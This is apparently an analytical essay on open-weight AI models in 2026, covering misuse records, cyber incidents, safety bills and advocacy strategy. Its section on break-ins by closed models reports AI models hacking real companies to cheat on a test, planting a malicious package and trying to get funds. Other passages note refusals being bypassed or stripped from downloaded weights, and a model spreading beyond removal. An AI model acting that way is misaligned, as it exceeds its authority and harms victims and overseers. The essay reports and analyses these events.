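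DeepSeek may have changed its position the most. In January 2025 it published R1, which rivalled o1, and left downloaders to add their own filter. A policy summary that briefly appeared on its website in December 2026 described conditions under which it would keep a model's weights private. Under those rules, DeepSeek would probably have had to analyse R1 further before publishing it, because R1 was stronger than earlier open models.

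## Recorded harm from open-weight models

No known catastrophe followed DeepSeek's R1, but the open models of 2026 are far better at hacking, and attackers have had them for only a few months. The public record of misuse is also incomplete, because developers of open models usually can't see how people use them.

### Why attacks with open models are hard to trace

If someone uses Claude to plan a break-in, Anthropic has the conversation on its servers and can connect it to an account. People can download open models anonymously from anywhere in the world, as the LessWrong post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate* points out, so the developer doesn't know who they are. Whoever runs the model is then responsible for logging and monitoring, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Some operators, such as banks, may keep careful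 logs, but extortionists presumably won't. Criminals who rent a hosted copy leave records with the hosting company, which may not be looking for signs of crime.

Suppose criminals carry out 20 attacks with the help of a model, and investigators have a 5% chance of publicly linking each attack to it. If those chances are independent, the chance that they link none of the 20 is:

(1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 36%

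If each attack had a 50% chance of being linked to the model, which might be realistic for a closed provider with complete logs, the chance that all 20 would go unlinked would fall to about one in a million. A lack of reports would then be strong evidence that nobody had carried out 20 attacks with the closed model, but weak evidence about the open one.

The absence of reports is more reassuring about large disasters than about smaller, scattered harms. If attackers had used an open model to shut down a country's power grid, people would know about the blackout even if nobody identified the model. A moderate rise in extortion, spread over thousands of small companies, could easily go unexplained.

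Harm that does occur is also hard to trace to open models. A victim may suspect AI because an attack was fast and skilful, but the attacker could have used an open model such as GLM-5.3, a jailbroken closed model or no model at all.

### Software flaws and attacks in 2026

On 22 June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 six days earlier. Uren (2026) wrote in a security newsletter on Lawfare that the agencies seemed to believe nobody could keep AI's offensive abilities from malicious actors any longer, and agreed with them.

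Four months later, so many critical flaws came to light at once that people began calling the month "Black October". The flaws included PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a platform that companies use to build software. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected hackers had stolen billions. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cautions against reading much into the suspected theft, since cryptocurrency companies have a long history of being robbed.

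By mid-November, security researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

At that steady share, attackers seem to have exploited about 1,400 flaws so far in 2026, roughly twice as many as in the whole of 2025, when they exploited fewer than 700. The 2026 figure may still rise, because attackers sometimes start using a flaw months after someone records it. The number of exploited flaws is only a rough guide to damage, because an attacker might use one flaw against a single website and another against thousands of companies.

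These figures don't show how much open models contributed. A vulnerability record describes the flaw and the affected software, but usually doesn't include which model found it. The best-documented contribution came from defenders using a closed model, Mythos Preview. Open models may matter more for exploiting flaws than for finding them, but attackers have no reason to report which models they used.

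Many of the flaws that defenders find also remain unfixed for some time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% had been fixed. An attacker with a capable open model might find some of the remaining flaws independently.

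### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert had been confident that open models posed little cyber risk. After Anthropic announced Mythos, he argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the 6 to 18 months open models took to reproduce a closed lab's capabilities were "a total blessing". GLM-5.3 came out only about four months after the announcement. Anthropic had Mythos before announcing it, so the full delay was somewhat longer, but it was probably near the bottom of Lambert's range or below it.

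In early October, Lambert went further and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed in the month or so since GLM-5.3's weights came out. He expected that a Mythos release would have led to more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a sudden jump. He thought people who warned about open weights had made a falsifiable prediction of harm on a new scale and were likely to be wrong.

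Black October began within weeks. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and that he was not a cybersecurity expert. He distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder to keep people secure and public infrastructure failing. The first was clearly happening. He thought the chaos had so far affected only those running large digital products, but accepted that this could change.

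Lambert also regretted the word "fine". It suited people who already expected a difficult period, but understated how much he now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software. He gave more credit to safety advocates who had predicted instability without predicting collapse, citing Mowshowitz, who had written in April that Mythos would bring "chaos" if attackers had it. He thought Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had exaggerated by saying it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states.

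Lambert remains fairly calm mainly because an attack takes several steps. To use the Firefox attack that Epoch AI's researchers built with GLM-5.3, a criminal would still have to put a web page online and get people to visit it. These steps do take effort, but criminals have been luring people to malicious websites for decades.

Lambert's claim about April is harder to defend using evidence from September. Wiblin was describing what would happen if attackers got Mythos immediately, but GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had worked with Mythos for about four months. The absence of a disaster might therefore mean that the head start worked. But if the 4% repair rate in Anthropic's ledger is typical, the head start may not have accomplished much, which would make Lambert's claim more plausible.

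In a comment thread on Interconnects, one reader doubted that the bad period would be temporary, because defenders have to keep every vulnerability patched while attackers need only one that works. The reply was that software should eventually contain fewer vulnerabilities once everyone writes it with very strong AI. If so, an open release does most of its damage during the transition, and delaying it could prevent much of the harm; otherwise, a delay only postpones it.

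### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored below both on ExploitBench.

Z.ai took more care over this release than Chinese developers usually had. It delayed the weights and planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before. But Axios reports that Z.ai admitted it couldn't control what people did with the model after release.

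In their September report, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic likened GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview and concluded that Z.ai's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking abilities available to criminals. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), a post on a hosting company's blog, reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and that Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times. If both models had the same number of attempts, chance could easily account for the difference.

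These tests were simulated, so they measure what attackers could do with the model, not what anyone has done. According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. Because attacks are hard to attribute, this is evidence against a sudden disaster but not against a gradual increase in crime.

Anthropic's emphasis on weak safeguards is also slightly misplaced. Anthropic found that simple tricks usually got past GLM-5.3's refusals, but people who have the weights can remove the refusals altogether. *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026) describes GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller version that runs on $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware. Within about a week of its release, a group called DeAlignAI had published a copy with the refusals removed. Better refusals might have hindered people who use Z.ai's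 own service, but they would probably have lasted only days in the downloadable version. Anthropic's report is therefore better evidence against publishing the weights of any model this good at hacking than against Z.ai's safety training.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and critics suspect that closed companies exaggerate the danger to protect their business. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had already accused them in July, in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, of stepping up their lobbying against open competitors. Companies that support open models have interests too. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that Nvidia benefits when many developers train and run models but none is strong enough to make its own chips, and that Hugging Face earns its money from a platform for sharing models. CAISI, which sells no models, published a broadly similar view of GLM-5.3's abilities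 twelve days before Anthropic did. But CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win, so it isn't entirely disinterested either.

### Break-ins by closed models

In the best-documented AI attack of 2026, two closed models that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face in July to cheat on a test. One was the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. OpenAI had removed their guardrails to test their hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack a real company. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the models were out of OpenAI's control for several days before it noticed. The models also hacked other companies and compromised data belonging to another company's customer.

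Anthropic then checked whether its own models had done anything similar, and found that several had broken into three organisations, the first in April. One of them planted a malicious package in a public software repository and also made an unauthorised attempt to get at funds. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems they attacked were real. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* listed similar incidents at Meta, Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, and complained that the industry had known this could happen and had not taken basic precautions.

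Some people take these incidents as proof that the urgent danger lies inside the laboratories. A ban on open releases would not have prevented the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents. In *Lessons from the hacks*, Lambert (2026) attributes part of the problem to the pressure on the companies to keep growing in an extremely competitive market.

But the record overrepresents incidents involving closed models, because their developers keep logs. OpenAI could identify its models as the attackers, and Anthropic could look back over months of tests. If a hobbyist's open-weight agent accidentally broke into someone's network, perhaps nobody would have both the logs and a reason to come forward. The longer list of incidents involving closed models is therefore weak evidence that they are more dangerous than open ones. The damage in the known cases appears to have been limited.

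Supporters of open weights also use the Hugging Face attack to argue their case. American models refused to help the company investigate, so it used GLM-5.2, Axios reports. Ng called this a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. It is a good example, but GLM-5.2 would also be useful to an attacker because it doesn't refuse such requests. CAISI found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. Companies with closed models could meet much of this need by giving verified investigators access to models that don't refuse, provided they arranged it before an emergency.

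### Biological attacks and terrorism

Nobody seems to have publicly and credibly linked a biological attack to an open-weight model. An op-ed in Breaking Defense and a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, both published in autumn 2026, treat the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack as still to come. This leaves open whether someone has used a downloaded model in a failed or minor plot.

The absence of an attack is weak evidence that the risk is low. Biological attacks are rare, so a few months without one would be normal even if open models had doubled the danger. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It proposes that analysts systematically generate and refine scenarios of catastrophe before estimating their probabilities, since nobody can assign a probability to an event that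 no one has thought of. This would help analysts consider scenarios they might otherwise miss, but the probabilities would still rest largely on judgement.

A model's abilities provide some evidence of its risk when there is no record of attacks. Hiscott and Hendrycks mention SecureBio's review of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model. SecureBio rated the risk of the model substantially enabling a catastrophe as "very low but not negligible" for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and low but very uncertain for new kinds. GLM-5.2 has hacking scores similar to those of Opus 4.6, but they don't show that it carries the same biological risk.

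The first terrorist use of an open model may also be less dramatic than an engineered virus. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important uses, and that their effects will build up gradually. The op-ed in Breaking Defense argues that AI companies should take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. If an open model helped someone plan a bombing slightly better, more people could die without anyone learning that the model had played a part.

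### Observations that would count for each side

The Belfer Center paper *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Its lead author, Stephen Casper, also worked on the experiments with filtered training data. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the attack may occur.

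Committing to predictions in advance is useful because, after an attack, every party will be tempted to claim that it supports their view. But predictions about how an attack will happen can be tested only if one happens, and they don't show how likely an attack is.

Other observations could tell for or against open releases sooner.

| Observation | What it would support | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
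| Police find that someone who did serious damage relied on an open model, and closed models refuse the same requests | Opposing releases at that level of capability | The attacker might have managed without AI |
| Attackers exploit a much larger share of recorded flaws in the months after a strong open release | Opposing releases, or delaying them for longer | A new closed model may have come out at the same time |
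| The number of exploited flaws falls while models like GLM-5.3 remain available | Accepting releases at that level | Attackers may have switched to methods that need no software flaw |
| Small organisations use open models to find and fix their own flaws | Accepting releases | Organisations that publish their results may be better run than most |
| A company's internal model does serious damage before outsiders know it exists | Putting limits on frontier development first | Closed companies keep better records of such incidents |
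| A downloaded model spreads across other people's machines and survives attempts to remove it | Opposing releases because of loss of control | A person may be directing it |

The row about small organisations addresses a question in *The Dual Use Gap*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, about who receives the defensive benefits of AI. Even if AI helps defenders more than attackers overall, a local government or the volunteer maintainer of a small program may lack the tools and expertise to use it. Evidence that Microsoft or Google can protect itself with AI would therefore not show that a rural hospital can. The hospital's experience matters more to the argument because attackers can choose the weakest target.

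jyn's warning, published on 4 September 2026, gives defenders about a year. If attackers are exploiting far more flaws by September 2027, and investigators find open models behind a good share of the attacks, Lambert's confidence will look misplaced. A fall would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that people took the warning seriously and repaired their software.

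## The political cost of opposing open weights

Someone who thinks Z.ai should not have published GLM-5.3 still has to decide whether to campaign against the next release like it. A campaign takes money and staff away from other work, and it can turn people who agree with safety advocates about most things into opponents. A person can therefore consistently think a release is harmful, say so, and spend their effort elsewhere. Greenblatt explicitly distinguishes advocacy from saying "I think X is bad". He uses "advocacy" to mean things like writing op-eds, lobbying legislators, organising AI company employees and running social media campaigns.

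Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a restriction on releases by a, but lowers the chance of a treaty to halt frontier development by b, because it makes enemies of people whose support the treaty will need. If the restriction is worth R and the treaty is worth T, the campaign is worthwhile when:

a × R > b × T

For someone who values the treaty 100 times as much as the restriction, a campaign that raises the chance of a restriction by 5 percentage points is worthwhile only if it lowers the treaty's chance by less than 0.05 points. But a campaign can't lower the treaty's chance below zero, so someone who considers a treaty nearly hopeless has little to lose. A campaign might even help the treaty by recruiting people. Nobody has measured a campaign's effect on the chance of either the restriction or the treaty.

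### The case against campaigning

Greenblatt thinks that publishing models able to help amateurs make weapons would probably do more good than harm, which is one reason for him not to campaign against it. Another is that open weights are popular with several important groups, "at least at a vibes level", and a fight with their supporters would be politically damaging. He would rather press companies to keep their published safety commitments and be honest about their models' dangers. He would not want anyone to publish more capable models, but he isn't sure that advocacy would ever be productive even for those.

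In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he thinks a campaign for early restrictions would "burn 100% of our political capital and goodwill and still fail", because the coalition behind open weights is strong and completely convinced that it is right. He wants safety advocates to publish an honest prediction and take no action, leaving governments and civil society to respond after the first harm. He would still support good policies that happen to damage open weights, as long as the policies' supporters admit the damage.

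The term "political capital" implies a fixed sum that every campaign uses up, which is a reasonable way to describe the influence of an organisation that depends on private meetings with legislators and companies. It fits a protest group less well, because protests can attract volunteers and press attention, and a group that wants to shut down frontier development has few allies in the industry to lose.

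### Credibility, precedent and silence

One reply to Greenblatt was that some people should call dangerous releases a terrible idea in advance, so that they have credibility if something goes wrong. This is a good reason to speak up, which both Greenblatt and Alexander accept, but it isn't much of a reason to lobby. A warning also earns credibility only if it turns out to be right. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its GPT-2 model for nine months because of possible misuse, then published it after seeing no strong evidence of any. People who think AI companies exaggerate danger still bring this up. A warning about a specific ability within a set time, like jyn's one-year deadline for computer security, is riskier to make but earns more trust if it comes true.

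Another reply is that restrictions are easier to win before companies depend on open models. By July 2026 the four leading closed developers handled only 23% of the tokens on OpenRouter, so a ban would disrupt many more businesses now than in 2023. Greenblatt is unpersuaded because he thinks advocates would be getting into a big fight over a demand they might not believe in, for a win that is uncertain and fairly unimportant. His objection applies less to people like Elmore, who did believe in the demand.

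Staying silent about open weights can hurt safety advocates too. A halt to frontier development would also stop people from publishing stronger models, so a movement that demands a halt without mentioning open weights may seem to be hiding something. Alexander reports that some supporters of open weights already suspect safety advocates of organising the opposition, and he calls this a reasonable inference. A participant in *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, the LessWrong discussion about acceleration, regularly met people who thought safety researchers were very afraid of releasing current models. The participant believed this idea was false and was one of the few widespread ideas that stopped people from looking into AI safety at all.

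Advocates therefore suffer some of the political damage of opposing open weights even when they don't oppose them. Stating their position clearly might reduce that damage. MIRI's short guide to its treaty, for instance, doesn't mention released weights, although the treaty would cap their further training. A supporter of open models who learned of the cap later could easily feel misled.

When safety advocates stay silent, they also leave the debate mostly to people with products to sell. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* argues that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate and that everyone involved seems to keep it shallow. A safety group with no product would have an advantage in this debate, provided it had worked out which releases it opposes.

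### Asking only for a halt

In a November 2026 LessWrong post on self-improvement inside the leading companies, danielms argues that stopping frontier development doesn't require banning open weights, since people could keep using the open models they already have. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open models, and so has an interest in this conclusion.

This approach would let advocates cooperate with people who like open weights, and there is some evidence that they could. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a petition of 28 July in which 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose company had signed the industry letter defending open weights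 a few days earlier, and Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, had not. But they asked for the ability to slow down, which commits them to much less than a halt would.

A halt that covered only the closed companies would improve safety only briefly, because open developers would probably reach the leaders' stopping point within months. The halt would therefore have to cover open developers too, and they would presumably fight it. Chip makers would have even more reason to oppose a halt than to oppose a ban on publishing weights, since they would lose orders for the largest training runs. Asking only for a halt may therefore placate academics and small firms without making the halt any easier to win.

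A halt alone would also leave a gap, because a company could obey it and still publish the weights of a dangerous model it had already trained. Anyone who thinks Mythos is too dangerous to publish needs some rule about releases as well, even if they don't make it the centre of a campaign.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, is the best test so far of how a safety bill fares when it affects open models without banning them. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and cost over $100 million. No open-weight model was known to have used that much computation, and Llama 3.1 405B had used less than half as much. Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass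 casualties, and be able to shut the model down completely.

Opponents said the bill would cripple open development anyway. They expected companies to stop publishing weights for fear of being sued over downloaded copies, which developers cannot control. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that universities would suffer because they rely on open models. Andrew Ng and Meta also opposed the bill.

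Wiener amended the bill in response. The shutdown requirement would apply only to copies the developer controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model would become responsible for the result. The first change dealt with the complaint about shutdown, but the second dealt with only part of the complaint about liability, because the original developer remained responsible for cheaper modifications, and removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million.

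Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He didn't mention open weights. OpenAI and Google, which mostly sold closed models, had opposed the bill too, so it would have faced powerful opposition even if it had exempted open models.

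There is little evidence that open weights decided SB 1047's fate, though they may well have contributed. They gave professors and start-up founders a reason to join large companies in opposing the bill, which made the opposition look less self-interested. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down. SB 53 faced less resistance, but it also dropped so many of SB 1047's other requirements that nobody can tell how much the easier treatment of open developers helped.

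Alexander distinguishes between campaigning against open weights and supporting good policies that happen to damage them. SB 1047's sponsors were doing the latter and were still accused of wanting to end open-source AI. If that is typical, advocates who avoid the subject will preserve less goodwill than Alexander expects.

### The industry letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, the supporters of open weights were much better organised. Their letter on Microsoft's site had 25 signatories when it came out on 24 July (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). Willison counted 235 on 2 August, and a later version from that month lists about 270. Axios reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend. Most of the signatories are companies, including some with no obvious stake in AI policy, such as DoorDash and Spotify. A few are nonprofits, such as Mozilla,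 the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI. EleutherAI's researchers ran some of the experiments on filtering dangerous biology out of training data.

The letter makes a safety argument as well as a commercial one. It says that outsiders can't see when closed models fail, that a few closed models would be single points of failure for everyone who relies on them, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. It also warns that closed models would give a few providers control of critical technology. It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

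The letter also calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Alexander could accept that standard, but someone who worries about engineered pandemics could not, because the demonstrated harm might itself be a pandemic.

It is harder to say how strongly the signatories feel. The letter doesn't commit any of them to publishing a model, and Google and OpenAI could sign it while keeping their best weights private. In TheZvi, Mowshowitz covered it under the heading "People Just Say Yay Open Weights". A company may sign because its competitors have, and do nothing when a bill comes up for a vote. Still, 270 organisations is a lot of potential opposition, and nothing similar exists on the other side. Even Anthropic, the most prominent company not to sign, said it had never advocated a ban.

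### How the 2026 bills treat open weights

None of the three main safety proposals in Congress would ban the publication of weights outright.

The *FRONTIER Act* comes closest to a rule about releases. Republican Jay Obernolte and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have to publish a report on such a model's risks before or when releasing it, and publishing the weights counts as a change that can require a new report. Developers with large revenues and research budgets would also need outside audits. The largest would need continuing assessment by a licensed organisation that checks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

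The bill would let the commerce secretary order a developer to stop deploying a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final one would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat. An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. The secretary could therefore block a planned release, but couldn't stop an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights from using them.

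The bill partly avoids the problem that every open release makes the next one look harmless. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find elsewhere, but only if they can find it in a source other than an AI model. A developer couldn't excuse a model's answers about nerve agents by pointing out that a rival's open model gives the same ones. However, the definition covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a company's lawyers might argue that anything a downloadable model can do is publicly available.

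Today's open models would probably fall outside the act anyway. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, roughly ten times as many as its predecessor used. The act lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it to account for improvements in algorithms.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would cover companies that offer a model through a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would not cover a developer that only publishes weights, though a large cloud company that hosts an open model might have to be able to stop its own copies. The Department of Homeland Security would revise the definitions every year and would have to consider how each model's weights are made available, so it could extend the rules later. Ted Lieu, who co-wrote the bill, said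 in August that it would not affect open-weight models as written, but did not rule out including them in an "alert system". *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), on his office's website, quotes him calling open weights "a difficult problem".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further. They would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, doesn't mention open weights, but it defines superintelligence to include systems that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. That wording could matter a great deal for open models, which anyone can modify. The new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which it couldn't do for copies on private computers.

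| Bill | Effect on publishing weights | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A risk report for the largest models; an emergency order could block a release | In committee since 23 July; no further action listed in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None as written; regulators could revise the coverage | Introduced in late July |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Not mentioned; a pause would prevent stronger models | Announced on 3 September, without its full text |

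Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted a committee session on the bill in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the July referral when it was last updated that month. Sanders's office called his bill "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and its support was unclear, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

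Meanwhile, The Star reported that Congress did advance the bill to promote American open models. That fits Alexander's view of who would win a direct fight. But a bill that offers help to an industry may also simply meet less resistance than one that imposes duties on it, whatever legislators think of open weights.

### What polls can measure

Polls usually find that Americans want AI development to go slowly. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. But the survey doesn't measure how many of them would change their vote over AI, or accept a slower economy to get a pause.

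Poll results also depend heavily on wording. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled Californians three times about SB 1047 and found between 59% and 70% in favour. The state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. The two organisations described the bill differently, and most respondents probably had no view until someone read them a description, so Newsom would have learned little from either result about the risk of signing or vetoing it.

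Opinion on open weights is probably even harder to poll, since many people have presumably never heard the term. They might support a model described as free software that anyone can inspect, but oppose the same model if releasing it were described as giving terrorists an AI that no one can switch off. No public survey seems to show that the issue would decide many votes.

People who already worry about AI don't agree on a pause either. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #132 Part 2* said in 2025 that few of them favoured one at the time. It quoted an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum in which only 26% wanted to stop or pause AI globally. The effective altruism movement has supplied AI safety with much of its funding and staff. Elmore wrote that many people on Twitter took PauseAI's view for the movement's own, and added, "Sadly, it isn't." The poll's respondents were self-selected,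 and the July 2026 petition suggests that opinion inside the companies may have moved since. But an advocate who drops open weights to focus on a pause can't assume that even other safety advocates will follow.

### Allies gained and lost

Academics have the most direct reason to resist blanket opposition to open weights, because many of them work on downloaded models. They would find it easier to support a proposal that guarantees them structured access. Small firms worry about cost. Nearly 200 American start-ups urged Washington not to ban Chinese open-weight models, according to Ofonagoro's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have had such firms in mind. In a press release, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte stresses that the bill spares "smaller innovators", because its heavier duties apply only to companies that spend a great deal on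 AI.

Civil-liberties groups tend to fear concentrated power and surveillance. In March 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology joined Mozilla and several academics in urging the US government to protect openness in AI. Such groups might accept a narrow testing rule, but they would probably object to parts of MIRI's proposed treaty, such as tracking researchers. Safety advocates therefore wouldn't necessarily gain their support by campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development instead of against open weights.

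Child-protection groups could be allies for opponents of open weights. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Stephen Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who make sexual images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline, where nobody moderates the results. This harm is already happening, which gives it a political force that forecasts of catastrophe lack. But it comes mainly from image generators, so a law aimed at it might not cover frontier language models.

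Pause supporters are the easiest allies for opponents of open weights to keep. Elmore noticed in 2023 that a pause attracts people with many different reasons for wanting one. The same may be happening in wider politics, where Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both oppose data centres.

The table gives a rough judgement of how each group would respond to three demands.

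| Group | No frontier weight releases | Tests before release | A halt, with nothing about weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | Mostly opposed | Many could accept it, especially with structured access | Divided |
| Small firms | Opposed | Tolerant if exempt | Wary, but they keep the models they use |
| Civil-liberties groups | Mostly opposed | Depends on who runs the tests | Opposed if it needs heavy surveillance |
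| Child-protection groups | Possible allies | Possible allies if tests cover abuse images | Little reason to join |
| National-security officials | Allies against Chinese models only | Mostly supportive | Opposed unless China stops too |
| Pause supporters | Sympathetic, but many have other priorities | Many think it too weak | Allies |

Opponents of open weights have different aims from national-security officials, who may look like their most powerful potential allies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that the strongest case made in Washington against Chinese open weights is about trade. It quotes treasury secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". Bessent also wants more American open models, so he is unlikely to support a general ban.

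An alliance with these officials could also damage the plans of MIRI and PauseAI, which need China's agreement. If a campaign helped Washington shut out Moonshot and Z.ai while American companies kept publishing weights, Beijing would have good reason to see a proposed halt as another attempt to hold China back.
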